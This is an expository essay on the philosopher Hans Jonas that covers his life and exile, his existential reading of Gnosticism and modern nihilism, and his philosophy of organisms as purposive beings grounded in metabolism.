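# Hans Jonas: from the study of Gnosticism to an ethics of responsibility for technology

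## Hans Jonas's life and the ideas he started from

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher. His best-known book, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, appeared in German in 1979 and sets out an ethics for technologies whose effects reach far into the future. Before turning to this subject, he made his name as a historian of Gnosticism, a group of religious teachings from the first centuries CE which held that a lesser power had made the world and that the human spirit was a stranger in it. He then worked for some twenty years on a philosophy of living things. Exile and two wars interrupted his career, and he was past fifty before he had a secure professorship.

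### Germany, 1903–1933

Jonas grew up in Mönchengladbach, a textile town in the Rhineland, the second of three sons. His father, Gustav, ran a linen mill with about sixty workers, and his mother, Rosa Horowitz, was a rabbi's daughter. The *Hans Jonas-Handbuch* (Bongardt, Burckhart and colleagues, 2021) opens with a biography by Jürgen Nielsen-Sikora that draws on unpublished letters and describes a liberal, well-to-do household. Gustav belonged to an association that aimed to reconcile being Jewish with being German. Hans became a Zionist after the First World War, against his father's wishes.

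VoegelinView's *The Coherence of Biography and Philosophy* quotes Jonas's own recollection of an incident at school. A classmate reported that a torpedo had hit an English troopship, and the Latin teacher hoped that many had drowned. Jonas asked whether it was right to wish for that. The teacher supposed he meant that it was unchristian, but Jonas, the only Jew in the class, replied that he meant it was not humane. He considered the moment a turning point, though he did not say why.

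In 1921 Jonas entered the University of Freiburg to study with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, a method that describes things as they appear to consciousness. Husserl's seminar did not take first-semester students, so Jonas signed up for a beginners' class taught by a young instructor named Martin Heidegger. He understood almost none of it but was sure that it mattered. After studying in Berlin, at the university and at a liberal college for Jewish studies, he followed Heidegger to Marburg in the winter of 1924–25. There he also studied with Rudolf Bultmann, a Protestant scholar of the New Testament. The only other Jewish student in Bultmann's seminar was Hannah Arendt, later famous as a political theorist. She and Jonas became close friends.

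In an interview with Greisch and Gillen (1991), in *De la gnosis al Principio responsabilidad*, Jonas recalled that he came to Gnosticism through a talk he gave in Bultmann's seminar, on the knowledge of God in the Gospel of John. Bultmann was impressed and asked Heidegger whether Jonas could write his philosophy dissertation on the subject. Jonas called his entry into the field more or less an accident. He sat his oral examination with Heidegger on 29 February 1928 and took his doctorate with a thesis on the concept of gnosis, the Greek word for knowledge, which in Gnostic teachings meant the secret knowledge that frees the soul from the world. In 1930 he published a short book on Augustine and the problem of freedom.

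### Exile and war, 1933–1949

Jonas was in his home town on 30 January 1933 when he heard that Hitler had become chancellor. He later admitted that he had been among those who wanted the Nazis to have their turn in power, as a fever that the country had to sweat out. The boycott of 1 April changed his mind. He told Greisch and Gillen that a person could not live in a country that stripped him of civil rights, though neither he nor anyone he knew of was yet thinking of extermination. In September he left for London, where he could see his book on Gnosticism through the press more easily than from Jerusalem. The publisher tried to back out, but Bultmann, who edited the series, threatened to resign, and the first volume of *Gnosis und spätantiker Geist* ("Gnosis and the Spirit of Late Antiquity") came out in 1934.

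Short biographies disagree about when Jonas reached Palestine. The New School's *Hans Jonas* places him in Jerusalem by 1934, but Jonas himself gave the spring of 1935, as does the date list in the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas Biographie*. A letter of November 1934, in which he was still planning to visit his parents before the move, also suggests the later date. That plan fits poorly with a story he liked to tell, that on leaving Germany he swore to return only as a soldier of an occupying army. It is not known whether he made the visit.

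When Britain declared war in September 1939, Jonas wrote an appeal to Jewish men, which he reprinted in full in *Memoirs* (Jonas, 2008). It opens "This is our hour, this is our war" and calls for a Jewish legion on the western front. The British command responded politely but coolly. The French consul offered the Foreign Legion, which Jonas did not want, and the Jewish Agency, which represented Palestine's Jews to the British, gave him no encouragement. The British started forming volunteer units in Palestine only after the fall of France in 1940. At thirty-seven Jonas was too old for the infantry, and he joined the First Palestine Anti-Aircraft Battery. Wiese (2005), in *Jonas, Hans*, dates his enlistment to 1939, perhaps because he wrote the appeal that year. But 1940 is correct, because Jonas gave that date himself and did not turn thirty-seven until that May.

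Jonas served for five years as an artilleryman in Haifa, Cyprus and Italy, and from 1944 in the Jewish Brigade of the British army. He married Lore Weiner in 1943. Cut off from libraries, he wrote her long letters about life, the body and the natural sciences, and his second body of work grew out of these letters.

His unit crossed the Alps in July 1945 and was quartered in a Dutch village less than forty kilometres from Mönchengladbach. When he visited the town around the end of August, a local woman told him that his mother, Rosa, was dead. His father, Gustav, had died in 1938. After the November pogrom that year, the Nazis sent Hans's younger brother Georg to Dachau. Rosa already had a ship's ticket and an immigration certificate for Palestine, but she refused to leave while Georg was in the camp. She asked Hans to have the certificate reissued in Georg's name, and Georg got out in 1939.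 The Nazis deported her to the ghetto at Łódź and murdered her at Auschwitz in 1942. Jonas called this the great sorrow of his life and said that the wound had never closed. On the same tour he visited Bultmann and the philosopher Karl Jaspers. He did not visit Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933 and whose philosophy Jonas was by then leaving behind.

The Hebrew University in Jerusalem had a small philosophy department with no open posts, so Jonas taught there one semester at a time. In 1948 he served in another war, again in the artillery, this time in the new Israeli army. A fellowship from a Canadian foundation allowed him to leave, and in the summer of 1949 he crossed the Atlantic with his wife and their baby daughter.

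### Canada, New York and late fame

His first post, at a college of McGill University outside Montreal, ended in 1950 when the college closed for lack of money. He applied to universities across Canada without success until the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy pointed him to Carleton College in Ottawa. In 1951 he received two offers almost together, the Jerusalem professorship he had long wanted and a summer course at the New School for Social Research, a New York institution that had taken in many scholars fleeing Hitler. He taught the course, on the organism in theories of being since Descartes, and in October he turned Jerusalem down. He wrote to his friend Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, that he no longer travelled through life with the light luggage of earlier years. Scholem and others took his refusal as a betrayal of Zionism.

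By his own account, Jonas became a professor at the New School in 1955, though he was regularly in New York by the end of 1954. His family joined him in October 1955. He was fifty-two, and told Greisch and Gillen that such a career normally begins twenty years earlier, but that God had probably made up for it by giving him a long life. He stayed at the New School until he retired in 1976. In 1963 he broke with Arendt over her articles on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Lore Jonas mended the quarrel some years later. From 1969 he was also a fellow of the Hastings Center, a research institute for medical ethics near New York, where he argued with doctors and scientists as well as philosophers.

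Jonas wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* in his seventies, returning to German after decades of publishing in English. Rachel Salamander, the Munich bookseller whose taped conversations with him became his *Memoirs*, explains in her foreword that he felt time was short and could say exactly what he meant only in his mother tongue. The book made him a public figure in West Germany, and in 1987 he received the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade. In his *Laudatio*, the philosopher Robert Spaemann (1987) observed that Jonas would never have been a candidate if the prize had depended on how often an author used the word "peace". Jonas died at his home in New Rochelle, outside New York, on 5 February 1993.

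### The ideas behind the work

Dualism is the view that reality divides into two unlike kinds, such as spirit and world or mind and matter. Jonas worked on two versions of it. The Gnostics believed that the soul comes from elsewhere, that the body is its prison, and that salvation means escape. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes divided reality into extended things, which can be measured, and consciousness, which consists only of acts of thinking. Jonas saw value in dualism, telling Greisch and Gillen that by turning attention inward it made possible such explorations of the inner life as Augustine's *Confessions*. But he found it less and less adequate as an account of what exists, since a living body has both an inside and an outside and belongs wholly to neither half.

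Existential analysis is Heidegger's method of describing the basic structures of human existence. It starts from what existing is like for the person living it, rather than from a list of human properties. People find themselves in a world they did not choose. They know that they will die, and they can live their lives as their own or simply live as everyone else does. Heidegger held that all this rests on what he called care, meaning that a human being is a being whose own existence is at stake for it. Sixty years later Jonas still thought this a magnificent definition, but he complained that it left out the body, which has to be fed. As a student he applied the method to ancient texts. When a myth tells of a soul lost in a dark world under hostile rulers, the interpreter asks what experience of existence would lead people to tell such a story.

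Nihilism is the view that nothing in the world has value or gives human beings a reason to act. Jonas was most interested in a form that begins with a picture of the universe. Wiese describes what Jonas called "cosmic nihilism", in which the human being is a lonely element in an indifferent universe, separated from nature by an unbridgeable gulf. This view differs from despair, because someone may hold it cheerfully. But a person who holds it can appeal to nothing outside the human will to explain why one course of action is better than another.

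Purpose, which philosophers also call teleology, means being directed to an end. Jonas distinguished having a purpose of one's own from serving someone else's. A corkscrew is for opening bottles, but that purpose belongs to the people who make and use corkscrews, and nothing is at stake for the corkscrew. A dog looking for water seems different, because the end is the dog's own. Aristotle explained much of nature through ends, and modern physics dropped them from its explanations. It remains open whether nature contains no purposes or physics merely does not need them, and much of Jonas's later argument depends on the answer.

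The last idea is the distinction between claims about what is, such as "This infant will die without food," and claims about what ought to be, such as "Somebody ought to feed it." The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume pointed out that writers on morals move from the first to the second without explanation, and many philosophers since have held that facts alone cannot logically yield an obligation. Jonas wanted to close this gap. He argued to Greisch and Gillen that the idea of a value-free reality is itself modern. It was absent from medieval ethics, he said, and arose when natural scientists chose to confine themselves to what they could measure, which left values out.

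This is plausible as history, and it weakens the assumption that science has shown the world to be without value, but it does not by itself supply the missing step. A recent idea may still be correct, and Hume's point is about which conclusions follow from which premises, whoever noticed it. Jonas knew that he had more to do, and he admitted in the same interview that he could not turn his conviction that human beings are responsible to being itself into a rigorous theory.

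He saw the five ideas as connected. If mind and nature are wholly unlike, nature has no purposes, so nothing in it can determine what anyone ought to do. Obligation is then a human invention, and this brings us close to nihilism. The final step is the easiest to resist. Followers of Immanuel Kant ground duty in reason, and others ground it in agreements or human needs. None of them requires nature to have aims, or thinks that everything is therefore permitted. Jonas has to show that these alternatives fail, or at least that they fail for the new powers that technology has brought.

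### Three bodies of work

Jonas's work falls into three overlapping phases. The first, on religion, began in Marburg in the 1920s and produced two volumes on Gnosticism (1934 and 1954) and an English book, *The Gnostic Religion* (1958). The second, on the organism, began with his wartime letters and led to *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). In the third, from the late 1960s onward, he turned to technology and wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility*. In her introduction to the *Memoirs*, Lore Jonas described the first as a historical work about the past, the second as about the present and the third as about the future. It is less clear whether one line of thought connects them, and Jonas himself was unsure. Bongardt and colleagues trace his quarrel with Gnostic thinking through the philosophy of life and into the ethics, but circumstances also shaped his path, since a seminar paper led him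 to his first subject and the army took him away from it. If the ethics rests on the philosophy of the organism, a reader who rejects that philosophy has to give up or rebuild the ethics. Otherwise, the ethics can be judged on its own.

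## Jonas's reading of Gnosticism and modern nihilism, 1928–1963

Jonas's work on ancient religion left him with a question that occupied him for the rest of his life, which was what can oblige people who feel that they do not belong to the world. He first met this question in the Gnostic myths, and some twenty years later he found it again in the philosophy he had used to interpret them.

### How Jonas read the sources

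Earlier historians had mostly looked for the origins of Gnostic ideas, tracing one image to Iran, another to Babylon or to Plato. Jonas thought that no list of borrowings could explain why people had combined these ideas. In *Gnosis und spätantiker Geist* he used Heidegger's existential analysis to look for the attitude to life behind the ideas, and in *The Gnostic Religion* (1958) he presented the same interpretation to English readers with much less technical philosophy.

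His method depended on a process he called objectivation. People seldom describe their basic sense of life directly, and instead turn it into statements about things, for example that the sky has seven gates with a hostile guard at each. Jonas took this image as a sign of how far from home the Gnostics felt, where another historian might dismiss it as bad astronomy, and he worked back from the picture to the experience. Contradictions in the myths helped him do this. The Gnostics wanted to leave the world, yet they could describe leaving it only in worldly images, as a journey past gates and guards. *Jonasian Gnosticism* (Sariel, 2023) recounts that Jonas considered this a paradox but also "a real fact of existence". Bultmann applied the method to the New Testament, calling it demythologising, and acknowledged his debt to Jonas.

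In 1934 Jonas had to rely heavily on Christian writers who had described Gnostic teachings to refute them, such as Irenaeus, the second-century bishop of Lyons. He also had hymns and prayers of the Mandaeans, a religious community that survives in Iraq and Iran. Eleven years later, in 1945, an Egyptian villager named Mohamed Ali al-Samman found a collection of 52 texts near Nag Hammadi, many of them Gnostic.

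Jonas traced the Gnostic mood to the conquests of Alexander the Great in the fourth century BCE. Greek citizens had helped govern the cities they belonged to, and philosophers pictured the universe similarly, as a whole that is better than its parts and gives each part its place. The large monarchies that followed Alexander made no moral demands on their subjects, who withdrew into private life. The Greeks had lost their independence, and the priestly elites of the East had lost their intellectual standing. Eastern thought then took on Greek words, which Jonas compared to a mineral filling the hollow left by an older crystal and taking its shape, an image he borrowed from the historian Oswald Spengler. His main example was the word "cosmos", which to the Greeks meant a beautiful order. The Gnostics kept the word and the idea of order but saw that order as hostile to them.

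### The myth

No single Gnostic text contains the whole story. Jonas put together a basic myth from themes that he believed the various groups shared.

The Gnostic story begins with a God who is alien to the world. He neither made nor governs it, and nobody can learn about him by studying it. Jonas gave great weight to the word "alien", with which many Mandaean texts open. It describes God as seen from the world, but also the human being, who comes from God and is lost in a foreign country. At first this stranger is homesick. If he settles in and forgets where he came from, he is worse off, because he is then a stranger to himself as well.

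In Gnostic myth, a lower power made the world. Plato's *Timaeus* describes a divine craftsman, the demiurge, who is good and makes the world as good as its material allows. The Gnostics turned him into an ignorant or malicious being who often believes that he is the only god, and they frequently gave him the features of the God of the Hebrew Bible. Jonas spoke of "metaphysical antisemitism" and concluded that Gnosticism could not have grown out of Judaism. The archons, or rulers, serve under the demiurge. There is usually one for each planet, and their spheres surround the earth like the walls of a prison. Some groups counted 365 heavens, which Jonas took as an expression of how far from God they felt.

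The spirit inside this prison is a fragment of the divine that has fallen into the world or that the rulers have captured. The rulers made the body to hold it, and they also made the soul, by which the Gnostics meant a person's appetites, passions and ordinary character. In the language of the texts, the spirit is asleep or drunk and does not know what it is. If the rulers made human desires and character, a Gnostic cannot learn how to live by asking what human beings naturally want or do well.

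The rulers govern through fate. The Stoics had also believed that fate rules everything, but they identified it with a divine reason in which human reason shares, so a wise person could agree with it. The Gnostics experienced the same order as tyranny. Jonas pointed out that they objected to the completeness of the world's order, not to chaos. Fate extended to morality too, because the demiurge who had set the planets on their courses had also issued the law of Moses. The spirit owed nothing to this author of both natural and moral law.

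Salvation comes through knowledge. Nothing in the world points beyond it, so a messenger has to break in from outside and wake the sleeper with a call. He tells people where they came from and how to get back. After death the spirit climbs through the planetary spheres, and at each one it gives back the part of the soul that the planet had contributed. The followers of the second-century teacher Valentinus also taught that ignorance within the divine realm had caused the world, so each person who gains knowledge helps to undo the original accident and reunite God with himself. When the last spirit has returned, the world has no further reason to exist.

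### Lawlessness and abstinence

Two opposite ways of living follow from this story, one lawless and one ascetic, and Jonas found reports of both. If the moral law is the demiurge's instrument, a person who has knowledge is free to break it, and may even have a duty to do so to frustrate him. According to Irenaeus, the followers of Carpocrates taught that the soul must pass through every kind of action before the rulers lose their claim on it. On the ascetic path, a person who has knowledge refuses to use the world more than necessary. Marcion's followers declined to marry because children would help the creator fill his world.

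Jonas thought Gnostic libertines and ascetics alike refused any obligation to the world and any guidance from it on how to behave. He cited the third-century Greek philosopher Plotinus, who reproached the Gnostics for having no theory of virtue. In Greek ethics virtue meant developing one's natural abilities well, which makes no sense to someone who considers his nature something alien imposed on him. Jonas found libertinism more revealing than asceticism. He read it as the product of an "interregnum", a gap between two periods of accepted law. During this gap, people took the absence of obligation for freedom.

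The evidence for lawless Gnostics is weak. Nearly all of it comes from their enemies, who had a motive to accuse them of orgies, and the texts from Nag Hammadi tend to favour self-denial. The historian Michael Williams, whose criticism Sariel reports, thinks the evidence refutes this part of Jonas's picture outright. He also notes that some Gnostics voluntarily took part in public rites such as those of the imperial cult, which suggests that they were on fairly good terms with the society around them. This is a serious objection to Jonas's history but a weaker one to his analysis of the ideas, because a person who accepted the myth would have no reason to obey the demiurge, whether or not many people acted on this.

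### The 1952 essay

"Gnosticism and Modern Nihilism" appeared in 1952 in *Social Research*, the journal of the New School. Jonas revised it repeatedly. In the preface to a German collection of his essays, Jonas (1963) lists a German version from 1960. He also added the essay to the second edition of *The Gnostic Religion* as an epilogue.

Heidegger's concepts had worked so well on the Gnostic texts that for years Jonas took this as proof that they applied to human existence in every age. He compared himself to a man who believes he owns a key to all doors, tries it on one, and sees the door open. Once he had stopped believing that the key was universal, he wondered why it had fitted this particular lock. He began to think that the Gnostics and the existentialists might be describing a similar condition.

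Existentialism, the philosophy of Heidegger and, in France, of Jean-Paul Sartre, starts from the claim that human beings have no fixed nature and must make themselves through their choices. Jonas had used it to explain Gnosticism. He now did the reverse, explaining existentialism as the outlook of people who, like the Gnostics, had lost their place in the universe. If he was right, Heidegger had described one historical state of mind and presented it as the structure of all human existence.

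The good fit alone does not prove this, because a universal key would also have fitted Gnosticism. Jonas needed a case that the key did not fit, and he had one in the older Greek and Roman attitude to the cosmos. In *The Gnostic Religion* he quotes three pages of Cicero, the Roman statesman and writer, on the Stoic universe, in which human beings are at home because they share its reason. Heidegger could reply that the Stoics were hiding from the truth about their existence. That reply is hard to refute, but also hard to support without assuming that the key is universal.

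Jonas may also have tidied up his story in retrospect. Sariel cites a letter to Heidegger in which Dietrich Mahnke, who had assessed the dissertation unfavourably in 1928, warned that Jonas's use of existentialist language was really a parody. On Sariel's reading, Mahnke had noticed that Jonas used Heidegger's terms to approximate the Gnostic view of the world, not as a universal key. If so, Jonas had doubts about the universal key much earlier than the essay implies.

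Jonas dated the modern condition to the seventeenth century. The French mathematician and religious thinker Blaise Pascal wrote that he was frightened by infinite spaces of which he knew nothing and which knew nothing of him. Jonas stressed that the spaces knew nothing of Pascal. Size alone need not frighten anyone, since the philosopher Giordano Bruno had delighted in an infinite universe. But the new physics described a nature without aims, to which Pascal's existence meant nothing, and he could find no reason why he lived in one place or time rather than another. He called the human being a thinking reed, which the universe can crush without noticing but which knows what is happening to it. A Stoic would have said that thinking connects us to the universe, but for Pascal it shows that we are alone.

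Pascal still believed in a hidden God. He could see God's power in nature, but not God's goodness. Jonas argued that once people stop believing even in this God, they can no longer discover values in the world. They have to create values by an act of will, and they can withdraw them in the same way.

Jonas compared Gnostic lawlessness with the situation after Friedrich Nietzsche announced that God was dead. Heidegger took this to mean that obligatory values were no longer possible, and Sartre concluded that everything is permitted. The Gnostic God is too remote to command anything, and for the modern nihilist God does not exist, so in both cases no outside norm binds the self. Jonas conceded that Gnostic lawlessness was crude compared with its modern counterpart.

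Jonas found the closest parallel in Heidegger's term "thrownness", which refers to the fact that nobody chooses the world they live in. The Mandaeans had already spoken of life thrown into the world and of the soul thrown into the body. According to a Valentinian formula, we are freed by knowing who we were and what we have become, where we were and where we have been thrown, where we are hurrying to and what we are saved from. Jonas noticed that the formula includes a past and a future but no present in which a person might live.

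He sorted the main concepts of Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) in the same way. Under the past he put thrownness and guilt, and under the future the anticipation of death and the resolve to be oneself. Under the present he found almost nothing except what Heidegger calls falling, a life of chatter and distraction. For Plato, the present was when the mind contemplates eternal things. Somebody who no longer believes in such things has nothing to keep him in the present, and rushes from a past he did not choose towards his death. Nature cannot take their place either. Heidegger regards mere natural objects as what remains when we strip things of their use to us, and Jonas saw this as a philosophical version of the indifferent nature that physics describes.

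This is why Jonas charged Heidegger with nihilism. Heidegger demands resolve but gives no reason to resolve on one thing rather than another. Cahana (2018), in *A Gnostic Critic of Modernity*, argues that Jonas used Gnosticism to expose both the nihilism in *Being and Time* and the philosophical failings that led to Heidegger's alliance with Nazism. But Jonas found the same nihilism in Sartre, who opposed the Nazis, so nihilism alone cannot explain why Heidegger joined them, and can at most explain why nothing in his philosophy stopped him.

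Heidegger's defenders can object that *Being and Time* begins by denying the gap between self and world, since it holds that a human being is always already in a world, among tools, tasks and other people. Jonas would have to answer that this world consists of human concerns. It makes us at home in our workshops and institutions but leaves out nature, which is what frightened Pascal.

In the passage most important for his later ethics, Jonas distinguishes Gnostic from modern nihilism. The Gnostics saw the world as hostile, but hostility is at least a relationship, since an enemy takes notice of you. A bad world also gives life a direction, if only a negative one, towards whatever is opposed to it. Nature as modern science describes it is indifferent to people and gives them no direction. "That nature does not care, one way or the other, is the true abyss," Jonas wrote, and he therefore judged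 modern nihilism to be far more radical than the ancient kind.

Jonas argued that modern nihilism is inconsistent. A Gnostic who says that he was thrown into the world can name the place he came from and the powers that threw him. Heidegger kept the idea that we are thrown into the world but removed anyone who could have thrown us. If there is nothing outside nature, then nature produced us, and an indifferent nature has produced beings who care. Jonas thought this should make us doubt whether nature is as indifferent as physicists describe it.

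This argument is weaker than it looks, because products often have properties that their causes lack. Since Charles Darwin, biologists have explained how a process without aims can produce animals that have them, so caring beings in an uncaring universe are surprising but not contradictory. Jonas can fairly claim that human beings are part of nature, so a complete description of nature must include caring. It does not follow that the rest of nature cares, or that nature cared before there were living things.

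He did not recommend a return to any ancient view either. At the end of the essay he warns against both the isolated self of the existentialists, facing an indifferent universe, and a naturalism that treats human beings as natural objects like any other and so abolishes what is distinctive about them. He hoped for a third way that would avoid the split between humans and nature and still keep what the dualists had understood about human inwardness. He left open, as a question for philosophy, whether one existed, and his own search led him to biology.

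Jonas concluded that ethical obligation requires a nature that is not indifferent to value. He did not think turning away from the world was enough to guide conduct, because it did not tell the Gnostics whether to break all the world's rules or to fast, and it gave them no reason to preserve anything in it. The Marcionites who refused to have children acted consistently with their rejection of the world. An ethics that asks people to keep the world fit for their descendants has to hold that something in the world is worth keeping. The Gnostics had ruled this out and, in Jonas's view, so had the existentialists.

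### The dispute over what Jonas's theory was

For much of the twentieth century, scholars of early Christianity took Jonas to mean that people at any time may feel they do not belong in the world. On this reading, such alienation is the truth about human existence, and the Gnostics had the courage to face it and expressed it in their myths. The religious historian Elaine Pagels summarised his analysis along these lines, writing that many people in the Gnostics' time felt profoundly alienated and longed for a miraculous escape.

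Sariel argues that this theory was never Jonas's. In Sariel's reading, Jonas held that everything people can think about belongs to one connected whole, a view that owed much to the neo-Kantians, a school of philosophers prominent in Marburg before Heidegger arrived. Jonas called the sense of belonging to this whole authentic and the sense of separation from it inauthentic. He saw Gnosticism as a unique episode after Alexander's conquests, when people mistook the union of many cultures for the collapse of their own and invented, rather than discovered, the lonely self.

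The case draws on writings from throughout Jonas's career. In 1922, before he had met Bultmann, he published a paper on the Hebrew prophets in which dispersion prepares for reunion with God. In a 1938 lecture in memory of Husserl, he said that the Greeks had not known the abyss between self and world, and that Christianity and its Gnostic side had introduced it. The best evidence is a letter in which Scholem told Jonas that he himself saw gnosis as a structure that constantly recurs in religious thought, whereas Jonas saw it as a unique historical phenomenon with parallels elsewhere.

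Sariel is convincing on this point, but the larger claim, that a complete neo-Kantian system lay behind everything Jonas wrote, is a reconstruction. Jonas never called himself a neo-Kantian, and although his view resembles the German Idealists' doctrine of a single developing Spirit, he denied that they had influenced him directly. Sariel also reads the ending of the 1952 essay as a call for an improved "monistic naturalism", but Jonas uses that phrase there for one of the two dangers. And if he regarded Gnosticism simply as a mistake, it is odd that he kept going back to it. Cahana holds that Jonas drew on Gnosticism to the end, including the Nag Hammadi texts, for ideas that could heal modern thought.

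On the corrected account, Jonas did not reverse himself when his later ethics asked people to take responsibility for the world. The usual account implies that he did, because it has him begin by praising alienation as the truth about human beings. The corrected account also holds that alienation had historical causes, so nihilism is something that happened to people and that they can overcome. Franzini Tibaldeo likewise describes nihilism, as Jonas saw it, as a spiritual disease, which implies that health is possible.

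The second consequence, less welcome to Jonas's defenders, is that his Gnostic studies cannot serve as evidence that self and world belong together if he assumed this from the beginning and used it to decide which ancient attitudes were authentic. Sariel observes that another historian could apply the same method from a different starting point and reach different conclusions. Jonas would then have brought his belief in the unity of mind and nature to the texts, and would have to justify it elsewhere.

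Meanwhile scholars have come to doubt whether Gnosticism is a sound historical category. Jonas was still an authority in 1973, when the organisers of a colloquium on Gnosticism in Stockholm invited him to close it with the lecture that became *A Retrospective View* (1977). Also in 1973, Edwin Yamauchi showed that the evidence for a Gnosticism older than Christianity was poorly dated or relied on circular reasoning. This did not trouble Jonas, whose own history dealt with later teachers. Williams proposed giving up the category, and Karen King argued that Christian writers such as Irenaeus had practically invented it to mark rival Christians as outsiders. Many specialists now call their field Nag Hammadi studies and leave Jonas out of their surveys.

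If King is right, Jonas had only one clear case of a whole culture losing its place in the universe, not the two he believed he had. That would weaken his claim that a split between mind and world always leads to nihilism. His argument about the indifferent nature described by modern physics would be less affected, because it depends on Pascal and Heidegger rather than on the Gnostics.

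## Living things as beings with purposes, 1944–1966

Jonas ended his essay on nihilism by hoping for a way of thinking that would return human beings to nature without treating them as objects like any other. He had been looking for one for eight years, and hunger was one of his first clues. He told Greisch and Gillen that one day in Freiburg, surrounded by Marxist fellow students, he suddenly asked himself what help phenomenology could offer against hunger. Husserl's method could describe what it is like to be hungry or to have eaten enough. But Jonas could not learn from any analysis of consciousness that people get hungry because they have bodies, or how much food and oxygen a body needs. Heidegger's account of care left out the same things.

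Jonas objected to leaving this question to physiologists, though Husserl could have replied that they already answer it and that philosophers have other work to do. Physiologists measure oxygen and leave out feeling, phenomenologists do the reverse, and neither accounts for the hungry animal. In *Evoluce a svoboda* ("Evolution and Freedom"), a late essay that partly summarises his biology, Jonas (1992) complained that Western philosophers credit human beings alone with much that has its roots in organic life, while biologists must ignore the inward side of life because their rules confine them to physical facts. As a result, he wrote, life that scientists have completely explained in material terms is more of a riddle than unexplained life was.

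### Letters from an artilleryman

Jonas told Greisch and Gillen that a philosopher in uniform, with only a few pocket books, naturally turns to the problem he carries with him, the question of what he himself is. According to *A Greater Freedom* (2013), Lore sent him the latest biology publications, and he replied with love letters and teaching letters.

Jonas had suggested to his wife, Lore, that the world needs human beings to perceive it. She suspected that people project this demand onto the world. In January 1944, in *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, Jonas accepted this as a description of the human side, but he thought it treated the mind making the demand as if the world had not produced it. If we reject dualism, he reasoned, we must credit matter with producing life, the senses and thought. He concluded that matter had tended towards them from the start, because such a steady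 ascent could not have happened blindly. He gave no reason for ruling out a blind process except that he found it incredible.

The letter of 25 February is better because it starts from a small case, a single-celled creature in a drop of water. When the creature bumps into another body, it senses the contact and moves closer or draws back, and in doing so it separates itself from everything outside it. Jonas asked what sort of being could do this. A particle remains the same particle because its path through space and time has no gaps, and it does nothing to bring this about. A living thing remains the same only by constantly rebuilding itself as its matter comes and goes. In dead matter the form is incidental to the matter, and in an organism this is reversed. Jonas called the reversal an "ontological revolution", ontology being the study of what kinds of being there are, and he saw in it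 the first sign of freedom in the physical world.

He worked these ideas into a book, *Organism and Freedom*, which American publishers rejected (Hverven and Netland, *Projection or encounter?*, 2021). Archivportal-D's *Organism I* lists typescripts of the first chapter, from about 1960 to 1964, that he corrected by hand, cut apart and reassembled. He published parts of the material as essays and collected them in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). The original manuscript came out only in 2016. VoegelinView quotes his later judgement that the 1966 book was his "most important work because it contains the elements of a new ontology". He wanted discussions of his philosophy to begin with that book rather than with the Gnostics.

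### From metabolism to purpose

Metabolism is the exchange of matter and energy through which an organism renews its tissues and keeps its organs working. Jonas's argument begins with the fact that this exchange changes the matter the organism itself is made of. Over the years, some of a dog's food becomes part of its body, and much of the matter that used to make up its body returns to the surroundings.

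The dog's matter therefore cannot be what makes it the same dog after ten years. Jonas located its identity in its form, the organisation of the whole, which coincides with particular matter at any moment and with different matter later. In the February letter he warned against treating the form as a separate, soul-like thing that could exist alone, and equally against identifying the organism with its present matter.

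An organism has to maintain its form, which lasts only as long as it keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings. Jonas told Greisch and Gillen that a molecule, by contrast, simply goes on existing once it exists and has no interest in its own being. An animal survives from one minute to the next only through its own activity, such as breathing, and one day that activity will fail.

Jonas concluded from the possibility of failure that an organism has a stake in its own continuation. He extended Heidegger's concept of care from human beings to everything alive. Hverven and Netland point out that care in this sense can be a practical engagement without awareness, not only conscious worry. Care directs the organism toward the future, because what it is now depends on what it does next. The organism's purpose is to keep the process of living going rather than to reach a final state, since its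 only final state is death.

Jonas called the resulting condition needful freedom. Unlike a stone, an organism is free of any particular matter, but it must always have some matter and must keep getting more. Jonas treated this freedom and this need as two sides of one fact, because the organism's ability to exchange its matter is also a compulsion to do so. He added inwardness, by which he meant that the organism has, however dimly, a point of view from which its own continuation matters. Need also creates a first form of value, since food is good for the organism and poison is bad for it, whatever anybody thinks about either. In his 1979 book, Jonas took up the question of whether this obliges anyone else to do anything.

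Jonas's argument depends mostly on the step from saying that an organism is active to saying that it has something at stake. A process might maintain itself for a while and then break down without anything mattering to it. This worried even some of Jonas's admirers among the enactivists, a school in cognitive science that traces the mind to the bodily activity of living things. One of them, Ezequiel Di Paolo, argued that self-production alone does not amount to concern. The organism must also be adaptive, which roughly means that it can register when it is heading for trouble and change course. Without this ability, it would be either alive or dead, and nothing it did would distinguish faring well from faring badly.

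Jonas also allowed an exception to his premise, writing in a short appendix that the DNA and the nerve cells of higher animals take no part in metabolism and stay materially the same. Dheur and Saupe (2018), in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas*, correct him on both points and add that the correction suits his general line of thought. A nerve cell can last a lifetime, but it keeps replacing its proteins and fats. Jonas's argument would probably hold even if a few atoms were permanent, since it requires only that the organism's identity not consist in them.

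### A stone, a wave and a flame

On Jonas's account, a stone is no more than the sum of its parts. Each grain would be what it is without the others, and the stone lasts as long as the grains stay together. The same is true of a drop of water.

A wave is closer to a living thing, because it keeps its shape as it crosses a lake while the water in it constantly changes. But keeping a form through changing matter is not enough for life, and the wave does nothing to keep itself going. Each bit of water rises and falls because the water next to it pushes it, and "wave" is our name for the pattern.

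A candle flame is the hard case for this argument. It takes in wax vapour and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide and water while keeping its shape. Its heat melts the wax that feeds it, so it helps to sustain itself, and it can go out. It therefore seems to satisfy every step leading to the conclusion that a thing has a stake in its own existence, yet hardly anyone believes that a flame wants to burn. Hverven and Netland report that Di Paolo and colleagues consider it an open question whether flames and tornadoes are self-maintaining individuals in some minimal sense, but find no sign that they can regulate how they interact with their surroundings. A bacterium changes the way it swims when its sugar is running out, but a flame makes no such adjustment when its wax runs low.

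Jonas had the materials for this answer in *Organism and Freedom*, where he wrote that metabolism "cannot even be meaningfully described" without some sensitivity or irritability, the capacity to respond to a stimulus. So in his argument "metabolism" has to mean more than chemical exchange. It has to mean the self-renewal of a being that also responds to what helps or threatens it. This excludes the flame, but it also builds part of the conclusion into the definition, because a sceptic will ask whether the response involves any sensing or is only more chemistry. Jonas argued separately that devices built to respond to signals have no purposes.

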